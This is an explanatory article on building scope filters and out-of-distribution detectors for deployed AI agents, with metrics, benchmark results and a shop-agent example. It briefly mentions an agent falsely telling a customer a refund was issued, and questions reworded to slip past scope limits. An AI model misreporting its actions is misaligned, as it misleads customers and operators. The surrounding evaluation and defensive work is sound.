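# Detecting out-of-scope requests and unfamiliar environments for deployed AI agents

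## What has to be noticed, and the errors a detector can make

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal over several steps, calling tools (software functions such as an order lookup) or operating an interface such as a web browser. Its scope is the set of tasks and conditions that its operator, the company or person who deploys it, designed and tested it for. In use, the agent also meets situations outside that scope, such as when customers ask for unrelated things, web pages change their layout, or updates remove tools. The agent may well carry on anyway. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* that language models often fail silently, giving a fluent wrong answer when they should have abstained.

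A detector has to flag an out-of-scope request or unfamiliar environment early enough for the agent to use a fallback. A fallback is what the agent does after an alarm, such as refusing, asking the customer a question, handing over to a person or stopping. Many detection methods come from machine-learning research on inputs that differ from a model's training data, and some of the vocabulary comes from the safety engineering of self-driving cars.

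### One run of a shop's agent

A customer-service agent for an online shop might answer questions about orders, issue refunds up to a limit, and read a delivery company's tracking page in a browser. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) calls agents like this domain-specific, meaning that they have a fixed range of tasks and only the tools for those tasks. General-purpose agents take on open-ended work with broad tools.

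A customer writes that a kettle has not arrived and asks for a refund. The model plans to find the order, check where the parcel is, and issue a refund if the parcel is lost. It calls the order-lookup tool, which returns a record with the price and dispatch date. The software around the model adds this record to the context, the text that the model reads before each step. The agent then opens the tracking page, reads "lost in transit", calls the refund tool with the amount, receives a confirmation and writes back to the customer.

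In this loop, the operator can examine the request before the model acts on it, compare the plan with the available tools, inspect each tool call before it runs, and inspect whatever a tool or page returns before it enters the context. The operator can also compare records from many runs to find trends that no single run shows. Catching problems early matters because the context affects every later step. If the agent misreads the tracking page, the refund that follows is wrong too, even if the refund tool works correctly. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, describe errors of this kind cascading from step to step until the workflow no longer follows its original goal.

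### Four problems that occur separately

"Write my essay on the French Revolution" is an out-of-scope request, meaning one the operator does not want this agent to carry out. It is harmless, and the model could probably write a decent essay. Every tool works, the tracking page has not changed, and one such message among thousands is not a trend. The request is out of scope only because of what the operator wants, so a test of the model's abilities will not detect it.

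An infeasible task is one that the agent cannot properly complete with the tools, data and instructions it has. Suppose a faulty update removes the refund tool, and a customer then asks in ordinary words for a refund on a cracked mug. The amount is well under the limit and the request is in scope, so a filter that checks requests correctly accepts it. But the agent cannot issue the refund, and it may falsely tell the customer that it has done so.

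An unfamiliar environment can cause problems while the agent is carrying out a request. Suppose a delivery company redesigns its tracking page and puts the estimated date where the actual delivery date used to be. A customer's routine question about a delivery is still feasible, because the agent has all its tools and the answer is still somewhere on the page, but the agent may read the wrong date. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the general case, in which a language model's goal, tool interface or interaction protocol can change while the input text stays much the same.

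Drift is a change, sometimes a slow one, in the requests, interfaces, tools or data that an agent meets after deployment. Suppose the shop starts to sell furniture, and over half a year questions about two-person deliveries rise from one message in two hundred to one in ten. The operator wants the agent to answer these questions and tested a few of them. The agent can answer each one, and the only change is how common they are. But if it handles them slightly worse than other questions, its overall error rate rises. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2025), in *Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems*, treat drift as a sequence of inputs from outside the learned distribution and an outlier as a single such input. The furniture case doesn't fit these definitions well, because no message in it is unusual by itself.

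A page redesign is also drift, but sudden. An environment can be unfamiliar without any drift, though. For example, an order may ship with a second carrier whose page has looked the same for years but wasn't in the tests.

### The operational design domain

In automated driving, the operational design domain is the stated set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body BSI, lists restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, along with features of roads and traffic. A UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that the draft version required manufacturers to describe geographic limits,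 road types, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. Guidance from the University of York adds that the vehicle must notice when the conditions no longer hold and then reach a safe state, for instance by returning control to a driver.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, applied the concept to AI systems in general. She argues that nobody can assess the risks of a general model across every conceivable use, just as aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) includes both permission and ability in the domain of an agent built on a language model. A robot that can cross a crowded hospital corridor is still outside its domain if hospital policy bars it from the corridor at that hour.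 The shop agent's domain might list the languages and kinds of order it handles, the refund limit, the versions of its tools and the page layouts that the operator tested.

A written list has gaps, however. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate this with a traffic sign detector for European cars. Chinese signs are outside its domain, but the detector may also never have learned a rare European sign that is inside the domain, because few training images showed it. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) observe in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that engineers often use machine learning when they cannot write a full specification and have to rely on examples.

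### Unfamiliar compared with what

The traditional approach compares a new input with the model's training data. This is sensible for a small classifier with one known training set, but it works poorly for a language model trained on much of the web. Shaheen and Mendelson note that such training has blurred the boundary. The essay on the French Revolution is surely close to a great deal of training text, but the shop does not want it. The shop's internal order codes probably appear nowhere in that text, although they are the most normal thing the agent sees.

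There are also practical obstacles, since developers often do not disclose what they trained on, and training runs in stages, each with its own data. Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding instruction in an unusual format, which may resemble the pretraining data but not the data later used to teach the model to follow instructions. A clear case of unfamiliar input takes effort to construct. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) used a model trained only on simple machine-written stories, which should contain no typing errors, and then added typing errors to the test stories.

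An operator can avoid most of this by choosing the reference set, which is the collection of normal inputs that a detector compares each new input against. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) assembled about 40,000 ordinary prompts, none of them harmful, from three public collections and flagged prompts that lay far from these. The shop could use several thousand past messages that its staff handled as order questions, and keep separate reference sets for tracking pages and tool responses.

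An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one from a different source or population than the reference set, so the label depends on what that set contains. If the shop collects its reference messages in July, December's questions about returning gifts will look out-of-distribution, even though the shop wants them answered. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) distinguishes OOD inputs from outliers, which can be rare members of the same population as the reference set.

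Inputs can differ from the reference set in style or in meaning. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) illustrates a shift in style, called a "background" or "covariate" shift, with film and book reviews, which share words of praise but differ in the surrounding vocabulary. Its example of a shift in meaning, called a "semantic" shift, is a request for meal vouchers sent to a flight-booking system.

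Whether a detector should react to style is a design choice. *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on image classifiers, treats inputs that differ only in style as normal because the classifier should handle them, and Flehmig and colleagues warn that flagging such inputs can produce many false alarms. That reasoning suits customer messages, since someone who writes in slang about a late parcel should get an answer. It suits the tracking page less well, because a new layout may mislead the agent even when the facts are the same.

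Near OOD inputs are similar in style to normal inputs but different in meaning, while far OOD inputs differ in both. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) gives a near example from banking, where the normal requests concern transfers and the OOD request is for a balance. In its far example, the normal inputs are sentences from film reviews and the OOD input is a question about the first American in space. For the shop, a request to refund something bought at another shop is near OOD, and a request for computer code is far OOD.

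### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A detector gives each input a novelty score, which is higher the less the input resembles the reference set, and flags the input if the score is above a threshold. The score might measure the input's distance from the reference messages or how low a probability a language model assigns to the text. The table gives invented scores for ten requests to the shop agent, five in scope and five out of scope, with the threshold at 0.60.

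| Novelty score | Request | In scope? | Result at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | Where is order 4417? | Yes | Accepted |
| 0.12 | I'd like a refund for a cracked mug | Yes | Accepted |
| 0.19 | What does "held at depot" mean on my tracking page? | Yes | Accepted |
| 0.27 | Was I charged twice for the same lamp? | Yes | Accepted |
| 0.38 | Please refund the toaster I bought at another shop | No | Accepted (miss) |
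| 0.55 | Which lamp would suit a small bedroom? | No | Accepted (miss) |
| 0.64 | Help me word a complaint to my landlord | No | Flagged |
| 0.71 | oi wheres me parcel its nans bday tmrw!! | Yes | Flagged (false alarm) |
| 0.83 | Write my essay on the French Revolution | No | Flagged |
| 0.91 | Write Python code that sorts a list | No | Flagged |

The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable inputs that the detector wrongly flags, here one in five (20%). The miss rate is the share of out-of-scope or unfamiliar inputs that it wrongly accepts, here two in five (40%). Lowering the threshold to 0.50 catches the bedroom lamp and halves the misses. Raising it to 0.75 removes the false alarm on the birthday parcel but adds a third miss, the landlord. The share of alarms that are genuine depends on both rates and on how rare out-of-scope or unfamiliar inputs are.

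AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The requests in the table form 25 pairs of one out-of-scope and one in-scope request. The out-of-scope request scores higher in 22 of them, and the other three all involve the birthday parcel. The AUROC is therefore 22/25, or 0.88.

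FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is the detector's error rate on one class when the threshold is set so that it handles 95% of the other class correctly. Papers differ on which class is held at 95%, so the same detector and scores can give two different FPR95 figures. With five requests in each class, 95% has to mean all five. To accept every in-scope request, the shop must raise the threshold to 0.71, and the detector then misses three of the five out-of-scope requests, an FPR95 of 60%. To catch every out-of-scope request, the shop must lower the threshold below 0.38, and the detector then raises a false alarm on one of the five in-scope requests, an FPR95 of 20%.

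Before comparing error rates, a reader has to find out whether each paper fixes the detector's accuracy at 95% on normal inputs or on the inputs it should catch. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) accepts 95% of normal inputs and reports misses. Ganguly and colleagues catch 95% of harmful prompts and report false alarms, so their 2.0% on a benchmark of offensive language means that the detector flagged one safe prompt in fifty. The metric's name doesn't reliably show which error is reported. "FAR95" in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* counts false alarms, while "FAR@95" in Liu and colleagues counts misses, although "FAR" stands for "false alarm rate" in both. A survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), defines the figure as the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as normal, which is a miss rate, but then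 relates it to "false alarms".

An operator needs only normal data to set a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach to deriving an operational design domain from recorded conditions. It sets the cut-off using held-out normal records and a limit on wrongly excluded cases. Setting a threshold that catches 95% of bad inputs, however, requires a sample of bad inputs, and the result holds only for bad inputs like those in the sample.

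A detector with a high AUROC can still make many errors at the threshold an operator needs. Liu and colleagues tested LLaMA models from 2023 without further training, using a score based on the angle between text representations. They measured misses at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal inputs. With film-review sentences as the normal set and far OOD inputs, the smallest model had an AUROC of 0.99 and missed 0.6% of the OOD inputs. When half of a set of banking request types was normal and the other half was OOD, its AUROC was still 0.89, but it missed 59%. The largest model missed 20% in the banking test.

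Shaheen and Mendelson found a similar gap in 2026 with two newer but small models, using only in-scope examples for comparison. AUROC ranged from 0.92 to 0.99 on far OOD text. On a near OOD test with 150 narrow request types, it fell to 0.74 for the smaller model and 0.84 for the larger. They attributed the drop to internal features that were coarser than the request types. Near OOD inputs were easier to detect on another test with seven broader request types, where the two models scored 0.97 and 0.90.

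Some of the misses in such tests are arguable. When Shaheen and Mendelson used business news as the normal set and science and technology news as the out-of-scope set, the technology articles their detector accepted most readily were mostly about earnings and markets, often at technology companies. When they reversed the roles, the business articles it accepted were often about telecom networks and software releases. Similarly, a shop customer who asks whether a replacement shade will fit the lamp in order 4417 is asking both about an order and for product advice. Nobody can score the detector's answer until the operator decides which category the request belongs in.

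## Building a filter for out-of-scope requests

A scope filter classifies each customer message as in or out of scope before the agent acts on it. To build one, an operator writes down which requests are in scope, gathers example messages, has people label them, trains or prompts a model to apply the labels, and tests the model on new borderline messages.

### Writing the boundary

The shop first defines the boundary in a document written for people. In it, the shop lists requests the agent should handle, requests it should not, and requests that staff would argue about, with a decision for each.

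| Request | Group | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Where is order 4417? | Allowed | Handle |
| My mug arrived cracked and I'd like my money back | Allowed | Handle |
| Write my essay on the French Revolution | Forbidden | Decline |
| Please refund the toaster I bought at another shop | Forbidden | Decline and point to the other shop |
| Did my refund include the sales tax, and how do I enter it on my tax return? | Doubtful | Give the tax amount from the order record, decline the rest |
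| Your heater scorched my carpet. I want a refund, and can I sue you? | Doubtful | Pass the whole message to a person |

The tax question is hard because the order record answers only half of it. The complaint is hard because rejecting it turns away a customer with a dangerous heater, while accepting it may lead the agent to give legal advice about a claim against its own operator. A filter that outputs only "in scope" or "out of scope" can't express the right decision for either message, so the shop needs a third label for mixed messages or a step that splits a message into separate requests.

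As with the essay, it doesn't matter whether the model could answer. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that an assistant for configuring clinical research software could breach regulations or professional norms by giving a diagnosis, even a correct one.

How an operator divides the scope into categories also affects how well a filter works. Arora, Jain and Merugu (2024), in *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs*, gave language models between one and five categories of request, and broadened the categories by merging up to five narrow ones. The models got worse at spotting out-of-scope requests as the categories became broader or more numerous. Dividing a fixed scope into narrower categories produces more of them, so reducing one problem adds to the other. The shop can still avoid a label as broad as "customer service" when the shop means only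 orders, returns and refunds for its own goods.

### Gathering and labelling examples

The shop already has thousands of in-scope messages. Out-of-scope ones are harder to collect, because their variety has no limit and whoever writes them has to know exactly what the agent supports. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, paid people online to write queries for a dataset now called CLINC150. When they asked for out-of-scope queries, only about 69% of the results were out of scope. They also kept, as out-of-scope examples, queries that people had written for a supported request type but that matched none.

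An easy way to make more out-of-scope examples is to damage in-scope messages. Arora and colleagues deleted keywords from these messages or replaced them with random strings, then labelled the results out of scope. For example, "Refund my cracked mug" might become "blorf my cracked mug". The sentence pattern stays the same, so a classifier can't rely on the pattern alone. With these examples, a small classifier caught an average of 49% of out-of-scope queries across six datasets, up from 38%.

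Varied out-of-scope examples also help. In *Reducing the Scope of Language Models*, Yunis, Huo and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning a model to refuse irrelevant tasks worked best when the rejected examples covered many kinds of task. For its out-of-scope examples, *DROID* (2025) combines about 500 unrelated questions from a public reading-comprehension dataset with about 500 artificial points that lie between clusters of in-scope messages in the model's internal representation. The artificial points stand in for near misses, which the unrelated questions don't include.

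Language models can also write examples, but some of these will fit more than one label. *How DDAIR you?* (2026) uses embeddings to look for these ambiguous messages. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The method compares the embeddings of generated messages with those of the examples the language model worked from.

Two members of staff should then label each message without seeing each other's answers. When they disagree, the cause may be a slip or a gap in the boundary document. For a gap, the document's owner decides the case, adds it to the list, and has staff relabel similar messages. The rate of disagreement is worth recording because if two trained people agree on only 80% of the doubtful messages, a filter that matches one person's labels 95% of the time has partly learned that person's habits.

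Before training, the shop sets some messages aside for testing. Larson and colleagues kept each writer's in-scope queries in the same part of the dataset, so that near-copies could not appear in both the training and test sets. They divided the out-of-scope queries by writing prompt for the same reason.

### Four kinds of filter

An intent classifier sorts messages into the request types, or intents, that the agent supports, such as tracking a parcel or asking for a refund. With a reject option, it can also label a message "none of these", for instance when every intent's probability is below a threshold. An embedding comparison turns the scope description and the message into embeddings and rejects the message if the two embeddings are too far apart. This method doesn't need a list of intents.

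A pair classifier is a small model, trained on thousands of labelled pairs, that reads the scope description and the message and outputs a probability that the message is off-topic. A language model used as a judge is prompted with the scope description and asked to decide whether the message fits.

The small models are much faster. Arora and colleagues measured a median delay of 0.03 seconds for a small intent classifier and 1.6 to 11.8 seconds for seven large language models from 2023 and 2024. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (Chua, Chan and Khoo, 2024) reports about 0.03 seconds for pair classifiers on a modest graphics card.

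| Filter | Data needed | Delay and cost | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent classifier with reject option | Labelled messages for every request type | Hundredths of a second; needs retraining when the types change | Puts an unknown request into the closest known type |
| Embedding comparison | A scope description and some examples to set the threshold | One pass through a small model; no training | Misses requests that share the shop's vocabulary |
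| Pair classifier | Thousands of labelled pairs, which a language model can write | Hundredths of a second after training | Fails on kinds of message that the training pairs lacked |
| Language model as judge | A scope description and a test set | Often a second or more, and a paid model call for each message | Errs in both directions, depending on how it reads the description |

An intent classifier would probably label the request to refund a toaster bought at another shop as an ordinary refund request. An embedding comparison would probably accept it too, since nearly every word in the message fits the shop's business. A judge can apply a written rule that the purchase must come from this shop. A pair classifier can learn the distinction, but only if its training pairs include similar cases.

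### Good at known requests, poor at unknown ones

Before CLINC150, most public datasets for intent classifiers included only queries that belonged to one of the listed intents. For CLINC150, Larson and colleagues collected 22,500 queries for 150 intents in ten areas, including banking, travel and cooking. They also collected 1,200 out-of-scope queries in the same short, informal style, such as "how are my sports teams doing". They trained classifiers on 100 examples of each intent.

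The best of them used BERT, a 2018 language model that reads text rather than generating it. It assigned 96.9% of in-scope queries to the right intent. But when the team added "out of scope" as a 151st category with 100 training examples, BERT caught only 40% of the out-of-scope queries. Rejecting queries when the most likely intent had too low a probability raised this to 52%. The chatbot toolkit Rasa caught the most of any system, 66%, after training on 250 out-of-scope examples, and its in-scope accuracy was 91%.

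Larson and colleagues reported recall, the share of out-of-scope queries caught, because they considered misses worse than false alarms. A miss gives the user a completely wrong response, while a false alarm leads to a fallback message and another try. The difference in harm is larger for an agent that can issue refunds.

Large language models did better, but not well enough. Arora and colleagues tested seven of them on queries from real chatbots and a shopping forum. The best, Mistral Large, detected 64% of out-of-scope queries on average, compared with 49% for the small classifier trained on damaged sentences. On the forum queries, no model detected more than 27%.

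To save time, the same team built a hybrid that runs the small classifier several times with random parts of the network switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. If the predictions vary a lot, the hybrid sends the query to the large model. The hybrid responded in about half the time the large model took alone. Its average F1 score, which combines the share of correct labels with the share of cases found, was about two points lower than the large model's. When the team included the forum queries, the F1 gap was about four points.

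*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (Zaera, Popa and colleagues, 2025) develops this further with a small classifier that proposes an intent. A second step tries to rebuild the message's embedding from typical training examples. If the error is large, the system sends the message to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which receives the three most likely intents and either picks one or answers "out of scope". The researchers trained the Llama model without out-of-scope messages by pairing in-scope messages with three wrong intents and labelling those pairs out of scope.

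On queries to a mattress retailer, the hybrid caught 84% of out-of-scope messages, compared with 71.5% for an earlier method from Arora and colleagues. The hybrid also assigned the right intent to 76% of in-scope messages. Across three public datasets, sending every message to the larger model was no better than sending only the uncertain ones. Results were weaker on messages from the company's deployed system. When every message went to the Llama model, fine-tuning raised recall from 40% to 70%, but only about half of the messages the fine-tuned model labelled out of scope were out of scope.

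A hybrid can't correct an error that the small classifier makes confidently. At the strictest routing setting, 30% of the out-of-scope messages to a fitness-supplement retailer never reached the Llama model. Shortening the list of intents can also save effort. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) does this by passing the most likely intents to the LLM until their probabilities add up to a set total. But an out-of-scope message that looks like a plain refund request may never reach the LLM.

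Some recent work makes the rejecting model smaller instead. Xu, Kang and Lü (2026), in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding*, used an embedding model with only 22 million parameters and no further training. They divided each intent's example messages into two clusters and gave each cluster a radius

r = μ + λσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the examples' distances from the cluster's centre, and λ sets how generous the boundary is. The filter divides a new message's distance from each centre by that cluster's radius, and rejects the message if the smallest ratio is above 1. Using two clusters allows for intents that people express in quite different ways, such as "where's my parcel" and "it says delivered but it isn't here".

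When a quarter of CLINC150's intents were treated as known, the method's F1 score for out-of-scope messages was 95%. It fell to 87% when three quarters were known. On a dataset of programming questions, the same change lowered the score from 94% to 76%. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to overlap between known and unknown intents. Part of it may also be due to the makeup of the test, because F1 falls when out-of-scope messages make up a smaller share. The method still needed some out-of-scope examples to choose λ.

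### A filter trained without user data

Before launch, an operator has no real user messages to train a filter on. Chua and colleagues therefore trained pair classifiers entirely on generated data. They defined an off-topic prompt as one that is irrelevant to the domain or scope in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. They also listed difficult cases in advance, including very short messages, mixed languages and attempts to get around the scope. Singapore's Government Technology Agency has used the resulting filter internally since September 2024.

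The researchers then had GPT-4o write more than two million pairs of a system prompt and a user prompt, half on-topic and half off-topic. A system prompt might describe a healthcare policy assistant, and an off-topic user prompt might ask it for a Python program. To keep the pairs varied, they changed the domain, length and style, inserted random seed words and adjusted the randomness of GPT-4o's output. Their main experiments used only about 17,000 pairs for training and validation.

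They fine-tuned two small models. The bi-encoder, with 33 million parameters, turns the system prompt and the user prompt into separate embeddings, which additional trained layers compare. The cross-encoder reads both prompts as one text, so it can relate individual words in one to words in the other. The table gives results on 17,201 held-out generated pairs. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are off-topic.

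| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Fine-tuned bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4o, instructed to refuse off-topic prompts itself | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Comparison with six labelled examples | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Embedding comparison | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| ColBERT, a text-matching model, without fine-tuning | 0.72 | 0.73 |
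| Cross-encoder without fine-tuning | 0.53 | 0.93 |

The plain embedding comparison missed more than half of the off-topic prompts. Fine-tuning helped the cross-encoder most. Without it, the cross-encoder flagged almost as many acceptable prompts as off-topic ones.

These precision figures assume that half of all messages are off-topic. The false alarm rates calculated from the table are about 1% for the cross-encoder and about 5% for the judge. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 messages to the shop are off-topic. With the same error rates, both would flag nearly all 20, but the cross-encoder would also flag about 10 acceptable messages and the judge about 50.

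These error rates may not hold for other messages, since GPT-4o wrote both the training and test messages. Chua and colleagues therefore tested the classifiers on messages from other models. On 326 pairs from Gemini and Claude models, precision and recall stayed at 0.99 for both classifiers. On 29,635 pairs from a Llama model, recall fell to 0.94 for the cross-encoder and 0.90 for the bi-encoder. This is good evidence that the classifiers had not just memorized GPT-4o's style, but it doesn't show how they would handle messages from people.

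They also ran the classifiers on four outside collections of harmful or rule-breaking prompts, which they paired with random system prompts. The cross-encoder did worse than the bi-encoder on all four, with recall of 0.68 to 0.83 against the bi-encoder's 0.82 to 0.99. The cross-encoder had scored higher on the generated test, so an operator who relied on that score would have chosen the model that transferred less well, at least to prompts of this kind.

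Chua and colleagues acknowledge that generated data may differ from real use, that they tested mostly in English, and that they had not covered multi-turn conversations. They also note that "off-topic" means little when a system prompt allows almost anything. They recommend labelling a sample of real messages after launch and retraining the filter on them. Users of the agency's filter typically flagged messages with an off-topic probability above a cut-off between 0.4 and 0.6.

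### Language models as judges

OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts* describes a ready-made judge. The operator names a model, describes the permitted topics in ordinary language and sets a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. The sample configuration uses GPT-5, a threshold of 0.7 and a scope of customer support for an online shop, including "order status, returns, shipping, and product questions". Our shop does not want the agent to recommend lamps, so it would need to edit that text. It would also need to add the decisions on tax and legal questions, because a list of topics doesn't settle them.

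The check returns a flag, a confidence score and the threshold. The operator can also ask for a written reason, which is useful while refining the description, but OpenAI advises turning this off in production to save money. The sample result has no flag even though its confidence of 0.85 is above the threshold of 0.7, so the score seems to measure how sure the model is of its verdict, not how far the message is from the scope. The documentation quoted so far defines the flag as meaning that the content is off-topic, but another version of OpenAI's *Off Topic Prompts* gives it the opposite meaning, that the content "aligns with your business scope". The shop can find out which definition applies by sending the check a request for an essay and looking at the flag.

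A test on real messages gave much worse results than Chua and colleagues' synthetic test. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) built an off-topic filter for a chatbot that answers questions about a cash management product at JPMorgan Chase. They trained Gemma-3-1B, a small language model, on 250 real on-topic queries and 250 generated off-topic ones.

A classifier trained on real messages from one group and generated messages from the other may learn to recognize machine-written text instead of the topic. The team tried to make the generated queries more realistic. One model wrote them, and another guessed which of two queries was real and which was generated, then explained its guess. An optimizer used the explanations to improve the first model's prompt, and the cycle repeated.

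The test set had 154 on-topic and 46 off-topic queries, all real and labelled by people. The trained filter was right 76% of the time, and GPT-5.2, a large OpenAI model from December 2025, was right 72% of the time as a judge. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a filter that never flagged anything would have been right 77% of the time, so the team also averaged the F1 scores for the two classes. On this measure, the trained filter scored 0.66, GPT-5.2 scored 0.45, and a filter that flagged nothing would score about 0.44. The trained filter's score also fell to 0.45 when the team generated the training queries in one pass, without the cycle of guesses.

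The test covered only one application and 200 queries. Another language model wrote the judge's prompt, so GPT-5.2 might have done better with a careful description of the scope. Newer models may also do better. But the result gives operators good reason to distrust a score of 0.99 on generated messages until they have confirmed it on real ones.

### Probes

An operator who can see inside the agent's model can also use a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing a message). The probe leaves the model unchanged and can reject a message before the model writes anything.

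Yunis and colleagues trained probes on activations from every layer of a model. When the permitted tasks were mathematics and running programs, the probe rejected 93% of requests for unseen kinds of task and wrongly rejected 4% of permitted requests. When the permitted tasks were six kinds of language task, it rejected 91% of requests for unseen kinds of task and wrongly rejected 19% of permitted requests. Probes worked less well on smaller models. In a similar experiment, Delcourt, Baek and colleagues used simple probes to separate science and technology questions from others with over 90% accuracy, but they caution that their study was too small to show how widely this holds.

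Those boundaries are wide, and finer ones are harder to detect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SCOPE*, trained a probe on the single layer that best separated accepted from rejected examples. With travel requests in scope, the probe caught 94% of banking requests. Results conflicted when it had to distinguish some kinds of banking request from others. In one comparison its AUROC was 0.96, but in another analysis, with 38 request types in scope and 39 out of scope, its AUROC was 0.45 and it caught only 4% of out-of-scope requests. Li and colleagues note that a probe's performance depends on how well its out-of-scope training examples represent those it is later used on.

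They also tested banking requests that had been reworded without changing their meaning, which a scope filter should accept. The trained probe rejected 13% of them. A detector that measured distance from normal activations rejected all of them, because it reacted to the change in wording. For the shop, this favours a classifier trained on both in-scope and out-of-scope messages over one trained only on normal messages.

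### Testing near the boundary

The most useful messages for testing the filter are pairs that differ in one detail, such as "refund the toaster I bought from you" and "refund the toaster I bought at another shop". The shop can write such pairs for every decision in its boundary document. For the tax question, one message would ask how much tax the refund included, another how to report it, and a third would ask both. Requests for essays or Python code are less useful as tests because they are easy to recognize as out of scope.

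Each group of test messages needs its own error rate. If 900 of 1,000 test messages are plain order questions, a filter can get every doubtful one wrong and still look accurate. Error rates for small groups are imprecise. With 46 off-topic messages, as in the JPMorgan test, one message changes the miss rate by about two percentage points.

The filter has to see earlier messages in the conversation because some messages only make sense in context. For example, "And what about the other one?" may refer to a second parcel or to a second school essay. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) describes a suitable dataset of 1,080 conversations in nine domains that contain both on-topic and off-topic turns. *CantTalkAboutThis* (2024) fine-tuned models on generated conversations that wander off-topic, and they beat general-purpose models by a wide margin. However, every model, including the fine-tuned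 ones, did worse on a smaller set with more carefully constructed distractions.

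## Instructing the agent to refuse out-of-scope requests

Instead of using a separate filter, an operator can write the scope into the system prompt and rely on the agent's own model to refuse out-of-scope requests. This method takes the least work and computation because it needs no training data or extra model call, and the operator can change the scope by editing a few lines. The model also reads the whole conversation, so it can answer part of a request and refuse the rest, which a two-label filter can't do. For example, it can give the sales tax on a refund while declining to help with the tax return.

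The shop agent's instructions might tell it to handle orders, deliveries, returns and refunds for goods bought from this shop, and to decline everything else. They might also include a polite refusal for it to use and the boundary document's decisions on doubtful cases. The model may not always follow these instructions, and how often it does varies greatly between models.

### OffTopicEval

*OFFTOPICEVAL* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and six closed ones. It ran each model with 21 system prompts, each for a different agent, such as a bank's helper or a medical scheduler. Each prompt described the agent's role, what it should and shouldn't do, and how to decline, with examples.

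Each agent received three kinds of question. GPT-5 wrote 50 in-scope questions per agent, and three people checked them and replaced any that they did not all judge to be in scope. For plainly off-topic questions, every agent received the same 3,351 exam questions on subjects such as anatomy, law and physics. The third kind consisted of these exam questions reworded for each agent to look in scope while still asking for the same thing.

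The score combines the results on all three. Let A be the percentage of in-scope questions that the model accepts, and let R be the average of the percentages it refuses in the two off-topic sets. The score is the harmonic mean of A and R:

score = 2AR / (A + R).

Llama-3.3 70B accepted 99.62% of in-scope questions, which is A. It refused 69.73% of the plainly off-topic questions and 4.21% of the reworded ones, so R is (69.73 + 4.21) / 2 = 36.97. The score is the harmonic mean of A and R, 2 × 99.62 × 36.97 / (99.62 + 36.97) = 53.93. An ordinary average would be about 68. The harmonic mean stays closer to the lower number, so a model can't score well by accepting everything or refusing everything.

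The table gives results on English questions for eight of the models, all released in 2024 or 2025.

| Model | Weights | In-scope accepted | Plainly off-topic refused | Reworded off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | Open | 99.5% | 25.5% | 1.6% | 23.8 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | Open | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% | 53.9 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | Open | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.8 |
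| Mistral (24B) | Open | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 80.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Closed | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.1 |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Closed | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.5 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 got about 95% or more right on all three kinds of question. For models like these, a careful system prompt may be enough to stop ordinary off-topic messages. But Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller closed model, answered 92% of the plainly off-topic questions, and GPT-5 answered more than a third of the reworded ones. Rewording affected Mistral less than the other open models in the table, but Mistral also refused more than a quarter of in-scope questions.

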